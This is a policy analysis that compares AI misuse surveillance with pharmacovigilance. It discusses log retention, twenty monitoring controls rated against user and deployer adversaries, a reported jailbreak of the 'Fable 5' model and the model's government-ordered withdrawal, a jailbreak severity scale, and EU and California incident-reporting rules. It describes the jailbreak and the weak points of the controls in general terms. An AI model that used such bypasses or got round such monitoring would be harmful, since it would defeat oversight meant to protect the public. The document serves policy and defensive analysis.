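Companies often don't know how much harm a detected case did, either. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that the romance scam was taking in thousands of dollars a day, but couldn't verify this. In another operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, a difference that counting harmful outputs would miss.

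Companies could estimate the total number of cases, including hidden ones, by comparing their lists. Suppose one company finds 120 criminal operations, another finds 100, and 30 appear on both lists. The first company has found 30% of the second company's cases. If it also found 30% of all operations, the total is 120/0.3, or 400. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch.

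The method assumes that the same operations use both services and that each company finds them independently. If the companies warn each other about suspects, they will have too many cases in common and the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if many operations use only one service, because the companies will then have too few cases in common. The estimate would therefore be rough, but it would give some idea of how much the published cases leave out.

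### What the records leave out

Short retention periods can make it impossible to trace an accident to a particular setup, and they also limit what companies can learn about misuse. According to Ansari, as of May 2026 OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud platform keeps its own for 90 days under its standard terms and 60 days under special terms for some advanced models. Keeping flagged conversations for longer, as Anthropic does, helps only with misuse that looked suspicious at the time.

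Longer retention would put everyone's conversations at greater risk, including those of people who ask about an illness or a legal problem. Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to banks' financial reporting. Privacy law in many countries hasn't settled how much of this monitoring a government may require. A patient's adverse event report is a much smaller intrusion, because it discloses one episode that somebody chose to describe.

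Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users who seem to have used the services of both OpenAI and another American AI company for an apparent surveillance operation. That October, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI was increasingly finding groups that used several models. One company might see a request for a translation and another a request for a video, and neither request would reveal their shared purpose.

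Account records can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic found that criminals had used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has also seen attackers steal access to paid AI services. A regulator who counted misuse for each customer would blame the victim of the theft in such cases.

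A ban may not stop the harm, even when the company has identified the right user. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. Later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. They also mentioned AI models that the operators ran on their own equipment, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

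### Twenty controls and who can defeat them

Ansari rates 20 methods for monitoring AI models in use, verifying what they do, or restricting them. For 15 of these methods, at least one major AI provider already has the underlying technology in production. They include records of token use, identification of account holders, output filters, usage limits, and account suspension. Cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer is one of the five that aren't ready, because it takes far too much computing for the largest models.

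A technology can be on sale and still fail against someone determined to get round it, so Ansari also rates each control against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of resources, the highest being a state's, and four roles. The table shows the results for users, who send requests to a model, and deployers, who run it. The deployer figures for the two lower levels follow from his breakdown of the ratings.

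| Adversary's resources | Controls adequate against a user | Controls adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| State-level | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Ansari rates 17 controls inadequate and three partial against a state-level deployer. A state can run a model on its own computers, so another company's records, filters and account checks don't apply. The three partial controls are secure hardware that certifies what is running, cryptographic signatures on the model's use of tools, and usage limits. He rates usage limits partial because a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach a large scale. That reason seems weak for an intelligence service, which may need only one private copy.

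Users can remove a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. A separate filter or the power to suspend accounts may still work, but only while the altered model runs on a platform that someone else controls.

These ratings are informed judgements, since Ansari didn't test the controls in simulated attacks. A second person rated seven of the 20 controls for readiness, agreed with him on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. That check didn't cover the ratings against adversaries. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact scores, because almost all the controls need the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

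### Evidence from the victim's side

When people run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer has no records. Ansari concludes that no shared system exists for monitoring this use, and that governments would have to regulate the chips instead. Investigators can still look for traces where the harm occurred, much as a forensic laboratory examines a seized drug.

Google is well placed to learn about AI misuse from its victims because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's findings with misuse of Google's own Gemini models and other research, so it can cover attacks that used another company's model or one the attackers ran themselves. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already reported malware, used in real attacks, that drew on AI to change its behaviour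 while running. Investigators who find such malware on a victim's computer can study it without help from the model's developer.

In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one that uses a previously unknown software flaw) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this. Investigators could establish what the exploit did by examining it, but they had to infer that AI had helped to make it, which matters for any attempt to count such cases.

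## Whether a warning comes in time, and what can be done about it

Google may have found that exploit in time. Most warnings come only after someone has suffered harm, and their value depends on how much further harm they can prevent.

### From a new danger to a response

With both drugs and AI models, a new effect becomes possible, then someone uses the product in a way that produces it, someone notices it, investigators confirm the cause, and a company or regulator acts. The table compares the liver injury from Veozah with a method of bypassing the safeguards of Fable 5, the Anthropic model that the US government restricted in June 2026.

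| Step | Veozah | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The effect becomes possible | Approval in May 2023 | Release on 9 June 2026 |
| Somebody comes across it | A patient fell ill within 40 days of starting the drug | Amazon's researchers found it by 11 June |
| Investigators examine the cause | FDA reviewers linked the injury to the drug before acting | Anthropic and officials reviewed the evidence mostly after the restriction |
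| The government acts | New warning on 12 September 2024 | Export controls on 12 June 2026 |

The government took three days to act on Fable 5 and sixteen months to act on Veozah, partly because Amazon's researchers were looking for a bypass and didn't have to wait for someone to be harmed. The speed also had a drawback, since the model went offline while both sides were still arguing about what the researchers had found.

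Each new scaffold or jailbreak for an old model starts the sequence again, with a new wait for somebody to notice. The harm done during the wait depends on how often cases occur and how bad each one is. Suppose a regulator needs *k* usable reports, a share *q* of cases produces one, cases occur at a rate of *λ* a month, and the response comes *D* months after the last report needed. If each case does an amount of harm *s*, the expected harm before the response is

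*s*(*k*/*q* + *λD*)

In the earlier drug example, three reports are needed and 8% of cases are reported, so about 38 cases occur before the third report. If the response comes six months later, at 10 cases a month, another 60 occur, bringing the total to 98. Without a response, the drug would harm 1,200 people over ten years, so a response that stopped all further cases would prevent more than 90% of the harm.

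If a single case could kill 10,000 people, the formula gives 10,000 deaths even if the first case is certain to produce a report and the response is immediate. Surveillance could prevent a second attack, but it could help with the first only if something less serious gave a warning, such as a failed attempt or a user who kept asking a hosted model about a pathogen.

The formula assumes a steady rate of cases, which is too optimistic for a technique that people can copy. If criminals use a new technique 10 times in its first week and its use doubles every week, they will have used it 150 times after four weeks and 2,550 times after eight. At a steady 10 uses a week, the totals would be 40 and 80.

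Attackers often exploit a vulnerability within days of its disclosure, according to Rapid7 figures reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). At that speed, even the monthly summaries that European drug regulators use for some substances would often arrive after the attacks had begun. A public warning can also teach attackers the technique, whereas a warning that a drug damages the liver doesn't help anyone cause that damage.

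### Fable 5 is released and withdrawn

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unblock a wide range of harmful uses. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, because it doubts any developer can yet prevent them all.

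Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower one within days. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

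Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

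### What the government said

Lutnick's letter gave a reason beyond the jailbreak. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published in Dawn (2026).

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* thought the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleges in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company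 had never refused. Another official, quoted in Politico and then by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

The government gave its fullest on-the-record account in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, appeared before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting because of a phone call and told members the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When they asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law didn't require them to.

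Outsiders could not check that evaluation. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evidence. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asks whether other public models have the same ability and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. An administration official partly answered these questions by telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The Cato Institute complained in July that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation behind the order.

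### What Anthropic said

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports testing weaker models on the same flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unblocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

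Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask. Dawn reported that more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because they involved flaws that any good model can find. They don't show whether the same prompts would also help Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can. Trying the bypass on those harder flaws would have been more informative, but neither Anthropic's posts nor the officials' statements describe such a test. Fox Business did report that the bypass had opened the model's full cyber abilities, while Anthropic said it had exposed none of the abilities unique to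 the model.

### How access came back

On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgment included the safeguards Amazon had got round, which makes the original order harder to explain, unless officials were worried mainly about who might get the model or whether Anthropic would fix problems.

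The government attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

No one has confirmed that the bypass harmed anybody. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, and officials described risks rather than an actual attack. The case is therefore evidence about recall, but offers little evidence about how quickly surveillance would find a real harm. Because a tester found the problem, the closest equivalent in drug safety is a worrying laboratory result, not an adverse event report.

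As a recall, the shutdown was very fast, coming less than five hours after the letter. It was also far broader than the order required, because the company could not separate foreign users from Americans. The users affected included the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos to help protect the country. Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, developers could hardly release new models.

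### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, the shared measure that Riegler and colleagues found missing from this dispute. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Four scores determine which of five levels a jailbreak is given, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

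| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

The assessor first compares the jailbroken model with public tools, including other AI models. If a public tool can produce an equivalent result, the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is at level 0. Riegler and colleagues note that for the comparison to be fair, the public tool must work in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and without extra expert help. If the capability gain is above zero, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise this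 level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If the model did the same thing now, the jailbreak would rate level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

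On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would presumably rate level 0. If it had unlocked the model's full abilities, as officials claimed, it would rate much higher. With an agreed scale, both sides would have seen that they had to test the capability gain, though the scale would not have settled which account was right.

Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak is rated less serious on this scale as rival models improve, whereas a liver injury is just as serious when other drugs cause it too. If all the leading models gradually became able to help with a devastating attack, a jailbreak of any one of them could rate zero. Wallace and colleagues raised the same problem about comparing a new open-weight model only with those already available. A rating can also become too low if somebody builds a scaffold that gets more out of a jailbreak than the assessors did. Ratings would therefore need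 a date and a description of the scaffold, and someone would have to repeat the tests as tools improved.

Anthropic has tied its own response to the scale. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. These measures should shorten the time between noticing a jailbreak and acting on it, but they still depend on someone noticing it.

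### What a regulator or company can do after a warning

Drug regulators usually respond to a warning with better instructions, and withdrawals are rare. AI developers have stronger options when they host the model but much weaker ones when its weights are open. The table's AI entries are partly inferred from who controls the model.

| Response | Medicine | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
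|---|---|---|---|
| Make use safer | New warnings, extra blood tests | A new classifier, which covers every user at once | A safer version, which users can ignore |
| Restrict access | Smaller packages, tighter prescribing | Access only for customers the company has checked | Limits on hosting services, but not on private copies |
| Withdraw | Stop sales and recall stock | Switch the model off | Remove it from websites; private copies remain |

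A new drug label helps only if doctors and patients read and follow it, whereas a classifier works even on users who don't know about it or don't want it. A developer can therefore respond to deliberate misuse more effectively than a drug company can. But the new classifier for Fable 5 made the product slightly worse for honest programmers, and the harm to them from many such fixes could add up.

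Drug recalls are rarely complete because people keep old tablets at home, but those tablets eventually run out or expire. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep them indefinitely and make more copies. When a new technique makes an open-weight model dangerous, the main defense left is to protect potential targets, for example by repairing software flaws before attackers find them. There is no equally quick way to protect a population exposed to a new pathogen.

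Open-weight models also reduce the value of restricting a hosted one. Nextgov reports that while Fable 5 was offline, Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the major American developers' models. A recall may therefore delay attackers only briefly, while defenders who follow the rules lose a tool they were using.

### Who must report, and how soon

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the authorities "without undue delay" (*Recital 115*). The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for these reports. Companies can choose whether to follow the code, but those that don't must show they comply with the Act in some other way. The table gives the time limits for a first report from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the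 code.

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules on fundamental rights | 15 |

A company must report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model has a causal link to it, even without proof. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Most of these deadlines are no longer than the 15 days that drug companies have for serious cases. But none of them starts until the company learns that its model was involved, so they don't shorten the time it takes to find out. If an open-weight model runs on an attacker's computer, the company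 may never find out.

The obligations under EU law have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Riegler and colleagues, it can now demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among these powers. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, the Commission could not yet have ordered a shutdown.

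California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law is aimed at catastrophic risks, which according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A database of such cases would have too few entries for regulators to find patterns in it as they do in FAERS.

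The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025) says the public can't obtain them through records requests. The office's first annual report on the incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have.

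The US government has so far relied on the opposite combination, a strong power to restrict models and a voluntary process for sharing them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow that process. Some lawyers doubt those tools are legal. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover models that people use remotely, because the developer never sends the weights abroad.

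### Whether a new technique starts a new assessment

Incident reports come after harm, so a law that deals with growing capabilities must also specify when a company has to test an existing model again. The European code does this in some detail. Before releasing a model, a developer must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update that explanation if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the explanation.

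The code's examples of such grounds include most of the ways a model's capabilities can grow while its weights stay the same. The model may have gained access to more tools or inference compute, or people may have built it into new kinds of systems. Better evaluation methods also count, as do near misses involving the model or a similar one. The code doesn't mention prompts or scaffolds by name, but a published scaffold that greatly increased a model's success at cyberattacks would fit several of these examples, even if nobody had yet used it to cause harm.

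Developers also have to look for such changes. The code suggests that they monitor public forums, software repositories and known malware, and it requires them to run quick tests at set points, which they can define by time or inference compute. For their most capable models, they must send an updated explanation at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, but a developer that hasn't searched hard for new techniques could miss a change and skip the update in good faith.

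When a developer changes its own model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. When somebody else finds a new technique, the code allows "a reasonable amount of time", and the developer is the first to judge whether the technique matters enough. There is therefore no fixed deadline for acting on a discovery that might prevent an incident, although an incident that has already caused harm has a deadline in days.

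SB 53 has no similar list. It requires companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, keep it up to date, and summarise their assessments of each model. Whether a company retests an old model when a new scaffold appears will depend largely on its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they graded contained little about later enhancements.

The Amazon bypass probably would not have triggered a deadline under either set of rules, because nobody had established that it caused harm. Under the European code, Anthropic would have had to reconsider its explanation only if the bypass materially undermined that explanation, and Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. If the AI Office disagreed, it could now ask for information or run its own tests on the model.
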